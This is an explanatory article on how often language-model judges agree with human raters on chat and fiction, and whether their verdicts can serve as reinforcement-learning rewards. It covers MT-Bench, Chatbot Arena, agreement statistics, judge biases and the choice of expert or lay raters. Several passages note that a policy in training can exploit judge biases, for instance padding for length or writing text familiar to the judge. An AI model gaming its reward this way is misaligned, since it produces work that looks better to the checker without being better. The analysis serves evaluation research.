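# How well language model judges agree with human raters on chat and creative writing, and whether that is enough for reinforcement learning

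## What language model judges are and how agreement is measured

A language model judge is a language model prompted to score a piece of text or pick the better of two. The text is usually written by another model. Developers use judges for evaluation, to rank models or check whether a new version improves on the old one. They also use them in reinforcement learning, where the judge's score is the reward that training tries to increase. Most judges are off-the-shelf, meaning general-purpose models given a prompt but no special training for judging. The usual test of a judge is how often it agrees with human raters, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as agreement.

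### Why chat and fiction need a judge

Some tasks have answers that a short program can check. MT-Bench, the set of test questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, includes one that gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), which is 0. Another question asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. No simple program can check that, and the older automatic measures, which score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, also do badly because a good post may share very few words with the reference. Fiction is even harder to check against a fixed answer, since two competent readers can disagree about a story without either being mistaken.

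### What a judge takes in and gives out

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, define a judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more candidate texts and returns a verdict, with or without an explanation. The instruction contains the original task, the required form of the verdict, and any extra guidance, such as grading criteria or a reference answer.

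In pairwise comparison, the judge gets two answers to the same prompt. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a short explanation, and then choose A, B or a tie. The order of the answers can change the verdict. On pairs made deliberately similar, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. A common remedy is to run every comparison twice with the order swapped and record a tie when the verdicts conflict.

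In single-answer scoring, the judge reads one text and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair (8 instead of 28 for eight drafts), but it is worse at separating answers of similar quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chat answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, both answers got the same score 60% of the time. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 directly which answer was better, ties fell to 4%, and agreement with the reference labels (counting a tie as half right) rose from 60.5% to 80.6%.

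Either format can include a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has a model write five to seven specific criteria for each query and mark them as critical, important or nice to have. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, use prompt-specific rubrics as the reward for open-ended writing and also show them to the writing model. Rubrics make judges agree with each other more, but part of that effect comes from shared headings alone. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, found that three judges barely correlated, at about 0.24, when each wrote its own rubric. Giving them the same five headings (content, style, structure, language, creativity), with no criteria under them, restored 62% of the total agreement.

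A reward model also turns a text into a score, but it learns its standard from examples. Developers train it on pairs of answers with a known winner, teaching it to score the winner higher by minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the model's score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The pairs usually come from human preferences, but developers sometimes construct them. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) describes a reward model for writing whose losing answers came from prompts with some of the requirements deleted. As *JudgeBench* (2024) points out, a reward model scores each answer on its own, whereas a pairwise judge sees both. Changing a reward model's standard requires new data, whereas a judge only needs a rewritten prompt. Neither kind is clearly better. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 judges of both kinds on ranking chat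 models and found that several small reward models did about as well as much larger prompted models.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Suppose the model being trained, called the policy, receives the prompt "Write the opening of a story about a lighthouse keeper" and writes four drafts. A judge scores them 8, 6, 5 and 5 out of 10. Group-relative training (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, rewards each draft by how its score compares with the others. It subtracts the group's mean (6) from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (about 1.22), as *RePO* (2025) describes, which gives +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The training step then adjusts the policy to make the first draft more likely and the last two less likely, and the process repeats with other prompts. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) describes a real set-up of this kind, with four drafts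 per prompt, 500 training steps, and a fixed judge that is given a reference answer and scores each draft from 1 to 10.

If the judge adds two points to every draft's score for this prompt, the update stays the same because the mean also rises by two. If all four drafts get the same score, every result is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a one-point difference between nearly equal drafts can move the policy as much as a large difference. For example, scores of 6, 6, 6 and 7 produce exactly the same update as scores of 2, 2, 2 and 9.

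### Measures of agreement

Suppose a human rater and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, with these (invented) results:

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: A | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| Human: B | 6 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| Human: tie | 6 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 42 | 16 | 100 |

The agreement rate is the share of all comparisons, including ties, on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Here that is 30 + 30 + 8 out of 100, or 68%. Non-tie agreement counts only the 72 comparisons where both picked a winner, and they match on 60 of those, or 83%. Random guessing would score 33% on the first measure and 50% on the second, so the two figures are about equally far above chance. The well-known 85% for GPT-4 on MT-Bench is a non-tie figure.

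Cohen's kappa builds the chance level into the number:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. For the table it is 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 0.368, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.368) / (1 − 0.368), or 0.49. A kappa of 0 means agreement is at chance level, and 1 means it is perfect. On the 72 non-tie comparisons, kappa would be 0.67.

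*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and reports that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48. It attributes the gap to chance agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation, since 85% agreement on evenly split two-way verdicts gives a kappa of 0.70. Much of the remaining gap probably arises because the percentage excludes pairs that humans called ties, while the kappa seems to include them.

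Krippendorff's alpha is related to kappa and equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table it is 0.50, almost the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it handles more than two raters, and scores as well as verdicts, so 7 against 8 can count as a smaller disagreement than 7 against 2. It therefore suits studies in which several people rate the same stories.

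These numbers are usually compared with human-human agreement on the same items. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a human-human kappa of 0.80 on its data. Of the 54 judges it tested, 36 had scores that correlated strongly with the human scores (0.80 or more), but only 27 also reached a human-like kappa. A judge that scores everything two points too high can correlate perfectly with people while never giving the same score. This constant offset would be harmless in group-relative training.

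### Ranking models is easier than judging pairs

Many studies instead validate a judge by checking whether it ranks whole models in the same order as people do. The usual measures are Spearman's rho, which correlates the positions in the two rankings, and Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For example, nine models make 36 pairs. If 34 are in the same order and two are reversed, tau is (34 − 2)/36, or 0.89.

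A judge can rank models very well and still do badly on single comparisons. Suppose model X gives a better answer than model Y on 70% of prompts, and the judge picks the better answer 70% of the time, with random errors. The judge then prefers X on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of prompts. Over 400 prompts, it gets about 120 comparisons wrong but still ranks X above Y more than 99% of the time, because the errors largely cancel.

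Something similar happens with real votes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranked the nine models almost as the voters did, with a tau of 0.889 and a rho of 0.967, but their kappas on single comparisons were 0.27 and 0.30. If votes split evenly between the two sides, that corresponds to non-tie agreement of roughly 70%. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the votes, since each comparison has a single user's vote.

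Errors don't cancel out when they favour particular models. In the same study, GPT-6 Luna with its reasoning turned off favoured Anthropic's models far more than the voters did, and its tau was 0.167. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) shows a related effect in a simulation where every judge matches the human choice exactly 60% of the time. Judges that make more of their errors on pairs far apart in quality produce much worse rankings, while errors on close pairs have little effect.

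Rankings also overstate a judge's agreement with humans when the models differ widely in ability. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which covers judges of search results, warns that simply adding more varied systems can inflate the rank correlation. *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, finds that judges' correlation with human judgments is low when the models are close in ability.

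Training requires comparisons at the hard end of this range, because the drafts in a group answer the same prompt and come from the same policy, so they are often close in quality. On 5,000 Arena prompts with four answers each, Landesberg found that GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts that affect all answers to a prompt alike, which group-relative training subtracts out. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have given. These figures are only a loose guide to training, because most of the answers came from different models or set-ups and Landesberg tested selection without training a model.

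Agreement between judges shows a similar gap on writing. Song and colleagues compared three judges on 100 writing tasks and found a correlation between them of 0.99 for the ranking of 32 models, but 0.72 for individual texts. The comparison used no human ratings, so it doesn't measure how often the judges were right.

Agreement on pairs of drafts is therefore the more relevant measure for a reward, and a good model ranking is weak evidence that a judge will work as one. A judge with 70% agreement on pairs may still be usable, because training averages over many prompts, much as a ranking does, and random errors partly cancel. Systematic errors do not cancel, so a judge that overrates long drafts pushes the policy towards length at every step. We therefore need to know both how often a judge is wrong and whether its errors consistently favour certain kinds of draft. The error rate feeds into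 the signal factor, which is the fraction of the true reward difference that remains after the judge's errors.

### The decision and its steps

Someone who wants to train a fiction-writing model on a judge's scores has to decide whether the judge is good enough, preferably before paying for the training run. They first choose the human raters whose taste the model should learn, because a judge can agree well with casual readers and poorly with expert writers. They then measure how often the judge agrees with people, first on chat, where the early evidence comes from, and then on creative writing. They convert the agreement rate into an error rate for the reward and compare it with the error rate that reinforcement learning can tolerate. If the judge's error rate is lower, they train the model and have people read what it writes.

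## Testing a judge on open-ended chat: MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Much of the early trust in language model judges comes from MT-Bench, where GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, still cites the agreement of over 80% when it introduces judges. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the MT-Bench judge prompt as its example of using a language model in place of a reward model. The well-known 85% agreement figure depends on which models were compared and how agreement was counted, and both make it higher than the agreement a judge is likely to reach on a policy's own drafts.

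### The MT-Bench procedure

Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. Each question has a follow-up. For example, after the Hawaii blog post, the user asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, and three weaker open models, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. LLaMA-13B was a pretrained model with no training as an assistant.

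Six models make 15 pairs, which gives 1,200 comparisons on the opening questions and another 1,200 on the follow-ups. The language model judges evaluated each comparison twice, with the order of the two answers swapped, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties.

People judged only a sample of the answers. Fifty-eight labelers, mostly graduate students, each judged at least 20 questions for about $35 an hour, and they cast around 3,000 votes in total. For each vote, they saw two anonymous answers and nearly the same instructions as GPT-4, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly. For some questions, such as maths, they could also see a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues call the labelers experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, a much looser standard than professional writing experience.

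The agreement rate is then the chance that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen labeler give the same verdict on a randomly chosen comparison. For human-human agreement, the calculation uses two different labelers. The study repeated the GPT-4 part on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes:

| | All votes (guessing gives 33%) | Non-tie votes (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, opening question: GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
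| MT-Bench, opening question: two humans | 63% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% |
| MT-Bench, follow-up: two humans | 67% | 82% |
| Chatbot Arena: GPT-4 and a voter | 64% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena: two voters | no figure | no figure |

GPT-4's lead over the humans is small. The 81% comes from 479 pairs of votes, so its standard error is nearly 2 points even if the votes were independent. On the follow-up questions, with ties counted, the humans were slightly ahead. I read these numbers as rough parity.

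GPT-4 also scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, which is closer to how many reinforcement learning set-ups use a judge. When Zheng and colleagues compared those scores to judge answers to the opening questions, agreement excluding ties was again 85%, but agreement over all votes fell to 60%, partly because separate scores produce more ties.

### Chatbot Arena and the missing human baseline

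The Arena sample contained about 3,000 votes from 2,114 IP addresses. Visitors write their own prompts, so each pair of answers gets only one vote, and the votes alone can't show how often people agree with each other. The claim that GPT-4 matches people as often as they match each other is therefore based on MT-Bench.

A later paper from the same group, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), partly fills the gap. For that paper, graduate students at Berkeley rejudged 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. These experts didn't know which model was which, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

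| Agreement between | GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena voters and each expert | 72.8%, 77.8% | 73.8%, 83.1% |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 as judge and Arena voters | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GPT-4 as judge and each expert | 81.0%, 78.5% | 76.3%, 79.3% |

GPT-4 agreed with the voters about as often as an expert did. On the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, it agreed with the experts about as often as they agreed with each other, but on the Llama battles its agreement was roughly ten percentage points lower. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. When the two experts disagreed, it was mostly because the prompt had no single right answer.

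These match-ups were very one-sided, though. Arena voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time and to GPT-3.5-Turbo 76.3% of the time. Leaving ties aside, a judge that always voted for GPT-4-Turbo without reading either answer would have agreed with the voters at least as often as GPT-4 did. It would also have agreed with one of the experts on 89.4% of the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, ten points more than the other expert did. So the table supports treating Arena votes as reasonable evidence of which model is better, but it is weak evidence that people or models can tell which of two particular answers is better.

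### Ties

On the opening questions, Zheng and colleagues compared 1,343 GPT-4 verdicts with human votes. The non-tie figure covers only the 859 pairings in which both picked a winner. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human picked opposite winners in about 10% of all pairings, and that only one of them called a tie in about 24%. Roughly 70% of the disagreement was therefore about whether there was a winner.

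People disagree with each other in a similar way. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. The study kept the labels of five annotators, and in 63% of the disagreements among them, one called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. If verdicts were split evenly between the two sides, that would be 84% agreement, close to the 81% on MT-Bench.

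Leaving out human ties seems fairly harmless for training, since it doesn't matter much which of two equally good drafts gets the higher reward. Leaving out the judge's ties is a bigger problem, because many of them are cases where the verdict changed when the answers were shown in the opposite order. The non-tie figure therefore excludes the comparisons on which the judge was least reliable, and it excludes more of them for an inconsistent judge. On the Arena sample, Claude-v1 had a non-tie agreement of 84%, close to GPT-4's 87%, but that figure covers only 1,475 of its 3,062 comparisons, against 1,944 of 3,066 for GPT-4. Over all votes, Claude-v1 agreed with people 53% of the time and GPT-4 64%.

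Suppose a judge agrees with people on 87% of the pairs where its verdict stays the same when the two answers are swapped, and can only guess on the rest. If the rest make up a quarter of all pairs, a figure I made up for illustration, its overall agreement would be 0.75 × 87% + 0.25 × 50%, or about 78%. A judge that must always pick a winner will lose some accuracy in this way.

### Weak models in the pool

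In nine of the 15 MT-Bench pairs, a commercial model faced one of the three weak open models. These comparisons are mostly easy, and they raise GPT-4's average agreement with human raters above the roughly 70% it reached on the most closely matched pairs. The order of the answers also matters less when the models are unequal. When the order was swapped, 98.8% of verdicts on GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B stayed the same, compared with 67.5% for GPT-3.5 against Claude-v1.

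Another result in the same paper suggests that the pool was easy to judge. Without further training, Vicuna-13B failed to give a readable verdict in 22.5% to 78.8% of cases, depending on the prompt. After Zheng and colleagues trained it on 20,000 Arena votes to predict A, B or tie, its non-tie agreement on the Arena sample rose to 85.5%, within two points of GPT-4's. I think this is probably because many of the pairs had an obvious winner, or because the model learned some general features that voters like, though the training may have turned a small 2023 model into an excellent reader of answers.

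The 70% is therefore a better starting estimate than the 85% for a policy's own drafts. Even 70% may be a little high, because two different models of equal strength can still produce answers of very different quality on a given prompt.

### Can a judge agree with people more than people agree with each other?

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if its judgment is no better than a person's. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so agreement between people is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%.

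More generally, suppose a share p of people prefer the more popular answer. Two random people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and a judge that always picks the popular answer agrees with a random person with probability p. Human-human agreement on MT-Bench is 81%, which gives p ≈ 0.89, so no judge could match individual labelers on much more than 89% of non-tie comparisons. GPT-4's 85% is above the human-human figure and below this limit, and some of the remaining 15% is disagreement among the labelers rather than error by GPT-4.

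The effect is larger when people disagree more. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 online participants compared pairs of arguments, and two participants agreed only 56% of the time. The language model judge matched the majority verdict 72% of the time, which is 16 points higher. By the formula above, a typical participant would also match the majority more often than they match another participant, up to 67% of the time, so the judge's lead on the same measure could be as small as 5 points. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests on code summaries and commit messages. When raters disagree, comparing a judge with their pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass humans, so the study compares each judge with a matched human baseline instead.

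When an MT-Bench labeler's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the website showed the labeler GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Labelers said yes in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. This suggests that some of the disagreements were oversights by the labeler, but it's hard to say how many because the experiment had no control. Labelers might have been just as willing to change their minds after reading a fluent argument for the opposite verdict, or an explanation from another person. A more informative experiment would show people arguments for both sides, including in cases where they had agreed with GPT-4.

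### Order, padding and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues also looked for systematic errors. They tested the judges on pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to the opening questions, then swapped the order of the answers. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, partly because it favored the label "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56%.

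Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

The order of the answers mattered much more on some kinds of question. Verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped 86% of the time on maths and coding, 68% on roleplay and only 42% on writing. Roleplay and writing are the two categories close to fiction, so the writing result is a warning sign, although even people would sometimes struggle to tell the test's answers apart.

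To test for length bias, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information. They put the rephrased items before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item list with each point made twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in 2. GPT-4 did well, but the padding was crude, so the test doesn't show how it handles an answer lengthened by true but unnecessary detail, or a story with an extra paragraph of description.

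The evidence on self-preference was less clear. Compared with human votes, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher one, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to settle the question. In the later Arena comparison, GPT-4 as judge gave its close relative GPT-4-Turbo a 78.8% win rate against Llama-2-13B, while the voters gave it 81.2% and the experts 86.9% and 89.4%. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, later work found that judges recognise and favour their own text, and linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge as well as to which model family wrote it. If that's right, using a judge from a different company won't fully remove the problem.

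GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths questions that it could solve itself. In 20 trials it called an incorrect answer correct 14 times. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and giving it its own separately written solution as a reference reduced it to 3. The best remedy needs a reference answer, which usually doesn't exist for fiction.

Some of these errors would hurt training more than others. Swapping the answers or randomising their order deals with most of the order effect, because the policy can't control where its draft appears. But the policy can exploit the other errors by changing the length of its answers and learning to write the kind of text that is familiar to the judge. A test on existing answers may understate these errors, because the models that wrote those answers weren't trained to raise the judge's scores.

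### Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval

Researchers soon used GPT-4 judges to build cheap substitutes for the Arena's ranking. AlpacaEval has a judge compare each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model and reports a win rate. Longer answers tended to win, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length, and used it to estimate the win rate if the lengths were equal. This adjustment raised the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

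Arena-Hard uses difficult prompts from real Arena users. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reported a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard's ranking of models and the human ranking. Both correlations are for whole models, so they are weak evidence of how well a judge compares two drafts. The AlpacaEval correction is more useful for designing a reward, because it shows that GPT-4's preference for length was large enough to distort a ranking and that a simple statistical adjustment could remove much of the distortion.

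### Agreement with newer judges

Recent judges agree with current human votes about two thirds of the time, compared with 85% for the original GPT-4, even though they are much more capable.

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge about 5,100 battles that users had voted on in Search Arena, a version of the site where the models can search the web. GPT-4.1 and the voter picked the same winner 2,298 times and opposite winners 1,102 times, so they agreed in 67.6% of the 3,400 battles where both picked a winner. GPT-4.1 called a tie in only 4.25% of cases, while voters called 32% of the battles a tie or said both answers were bad. Counting ties, I estimate their agreement at about 48%.

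*LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chat answers containing advertising, reports similar results for newer models. With ties counted, the best untrained judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, matched the human labels 48% to 50% of the time. A majority vote among eight judges did worse than a single small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on human preferences. Several of the strongest judges agreed closely with one another, so including more of them added little independent information.

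*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, ran 21 open-weight judges on pairs where the human had picked a winner. Anything other than the human's choice counted as an error, including output that the researchers couldn't read as a verdict. *DSArena* (2026) covers some of the latest commercial judges, but on data-science reports rather than chat. Its users submit an analysis task, compare two anonymous reports and vote.

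| Judge | Human votes | Agreement where the human picked a winner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Search Arena | 67.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B (best of 21) | Chatbot Arena, 2025 release of 140,000 votes | 65.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | The same Chatbot Arena release | 64.0% |
| Average of the 21 judges | The same Chatbot Arena release | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (best of 21) | Arena-Expert | 66.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B (best of 21) | MT-Bench | 73.6% |
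| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DSArena reports | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | DSArena reports | 66.2% |

These numbers also fit the roughly 70% implied by Han and Kim's kappas for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on Arena votes.

The MT-Bench row of the *JudgeProfile* comparison uses the human votes from the original study, but no judge came near GPT-4's 85% on them. Qwen3.5-397B scored only 51.3%, which is hard to believe as a measure of its ability to compare answers. Much of the difference probably comes from how agreement was counted, so it would be wrong to conclude that judges have become worse since 2023. Zheng and colleagues dropped comparisons where the judge was inconsistent or called a tie, whereas Cao and colleagues showed the answers in only one order and counted every failure to match the human as an error.

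A further experiment supports this explanation. Cao and colleagues had each judge compare the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour and detail, then fitted weights to predict the human votes from these comparisons. Qwen3.5-397B's agreement with the human votes on MT-Bench rose from 51.3% to 80.2%, and the average judge's rose from 62% to 79%. The judges could apparently detect most of what mattered to the labelers, but their overall verdicts didn't reflect it.

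On the newer Arena votes, the same method helped much less. Average agreement rose from 60.4% to 63.8%, and the best judge reached only 67.2%, even though the weights came from about 3,000 votes of the same kind. One possible reason is that the competing models are now closer in quality. Another is that single votes from thousands of different people contain a lot of noise and personal taste, which no fixed set of weights can predict. Cao and colleagues also note that their method can't adjust the weights to the prompt, so a better judge might still agree with voters somewhat more often. Without repeated votes on the same pairs, we can't tell how much of the remaining disagreement, about a third of votes for the best judge, comes from the judge's errors.

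Differences in taste would also explain some of the disagreement among judges. When two of the stronger judges chose different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. That figure covers only the 22% of attribute comparisons where each judge's verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped, so it leaves out many unclear cases. Still, it suggests that judges often identify the same qualities in two answers but weigh them differently. A developer may be able to change that weighting with a prompt or a few hundred labels.

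### What crowd votes reward

High agreement with Arena votes is useful only if voters reward the right qualities in an answer. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. These voters write prompts about whatever interests them and rarely have a reason to spend several minutes checking an answer.

In *DSArena*, a recent example, users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for three judges. In 37 comparisons, one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these, and the judges in 68% to 78%. This is weak evidence that the judges chose better than the users, because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct and the sample is small. But the result does show that a judge can agree less with voters by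 giving less weight to presentation than they do.

In the full set of 2,038 votes, the longer report won 68.3% of the time. After adjusting for which models wrote the reports and for other features, such as the number of figures and tables, the study found no clear effect of word count. Longer reports seem to have won largely because they contained other things that users wanted. A judge that learned to prefer longer reports from these votes would predict the votes well but would be a bad reward, because a policy can add words without adding any of those things.

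Voters' standards also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes between models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who was voting can't explain all of it. The choice between the two answers was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend. This is a good reason to collect comparisons instead of asking people whether an answer is acceptable. The rise in "both are bad" votes also means that agreement rates with ties included aren't comparable across years, since a judge that rarely calls ties will agree with voters less often as they reject more pairs.

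Another criticism, from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), is that some developers could test several private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result. This inflates the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. With ten versions and a random error of 10 rating points in each, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Selective publication distorts the ranking more than the individual votes, so it matters less to someone who only wants the votes to test a judge. It can still matter indirectly if developers keep the versions that Arena voters like most, because later votes then compare answers that already suit those voters.

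The larger limitation for fiction is that little of this data concerns it. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena prompts into 600 topics, and the poetry topic contained 1.1% of the prompts. MT-Bench has only ten writing questions. A judge could match most of these votes and still judge stories badly, and the voters may not be the readers a fiction model should learn from.

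## Choosing human raters for creative writing

Choosing the raters is the first step because expert writers and ordinary readers often prefer different texts. The two groups also differ in how much their members agree with each other, and low agreement within a group limits how well any judge can match its ratings.

### Trained writers against prompted and fine-tuned models

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway, in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet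 and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, and each copy wrote one passage.

Raters then saw a human passage next to a model's passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. Three of the 28 writers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work. The general readers came from a pool of 516 college-educated people in the US and UK, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research.

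| Pairs | Readers | Chose the model's passage | Kappa within the group | Approximate human-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer against prompted model (150) | Expert writers | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
| Writer against prompted model (150) | General readers | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Writer against fine-tuned model (90) | Expert writers | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Writer against fine-tuned model (90) | General readers | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

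The shares for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios, which look larger because Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human's. This squares the ordinary odds. A 58% share, for example, gives odds of 1.38 and an odds ratio of about 1.9. Expert writers' "eight-fold" preference for human passages over those from prompted models is therefore a little under three to one in ordinary odds. The agreement rates are converted from kappa, assuming that the calculation used two verdicts, "human" and "model".

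Fine-tuning changed the experts' preference, but the agreement column matters more for choosing raters. On the prompted pairs, a judge that always picked the human passage would match an expert writer 73% of the time, almost as often as another expert would, so much of the experts' agreement could come from a shared dislike of the models' usual style. On the fine-tuned pairs, always picking the same side would match an expert only 58% of the time, yet two experts agreed about 84% of the time. This is good evidence that these writers share a standard for individual passages, although the sample is small. Each fine-tuned passage appeared in three pairs, so one very good or very bad passage counts three times.

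General readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. If two of them choose the same passage 55% of the time, then by the formula from the MT-Bench discussion, even a perfect predictor of the popular choice could match an individual reader at most about 66% of the time. For the expert writers on the same pairs, the limit is about 87%. Carelessness probably explains only part of the difference, because the researchers required written reasons and excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or had a model write their reasons.

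Readers also judged which passage was closer to the original author's style. General readers had no clear preference between the human passages and those from prompted models, while the expert writers again favoured the human ones. Both groups preferred passages from the fine-tuned models, which experts chose 74% of the time and general readers 80%.

The experts seem to object to prompted models partly because of their recognisable habits. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Expert writers were much less likely to choose passages with higher detection scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. General readers were far less sensitive to detectability, so training a policy on their votes would do less to remove these habits.

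### The reasons each group gives

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons behind the choices and interviewed 21 of the writers. The study has the same 28 experts, 50 authors and numbers of pairs, so its expert results aren't an independent replication. It reports 131 lay judges, five for each pair, and decides every pair by majority vote.

| Majority preferred the human passage for quality | Expert writers | Lay judges |
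|---|---|---|
| Against prompted models | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Against fine-tuned models | 37.8% | 31.1% |

Majority voting makes a group look more united than it is, because a two-to-one split counts the same as a unanimous vote. This is how 73% of individual expert choices can become a majority in 82.7% of pairs. Majority voting also hides the disagreement among lay judges, which was again large (kappas between 0.07 and 0.22).

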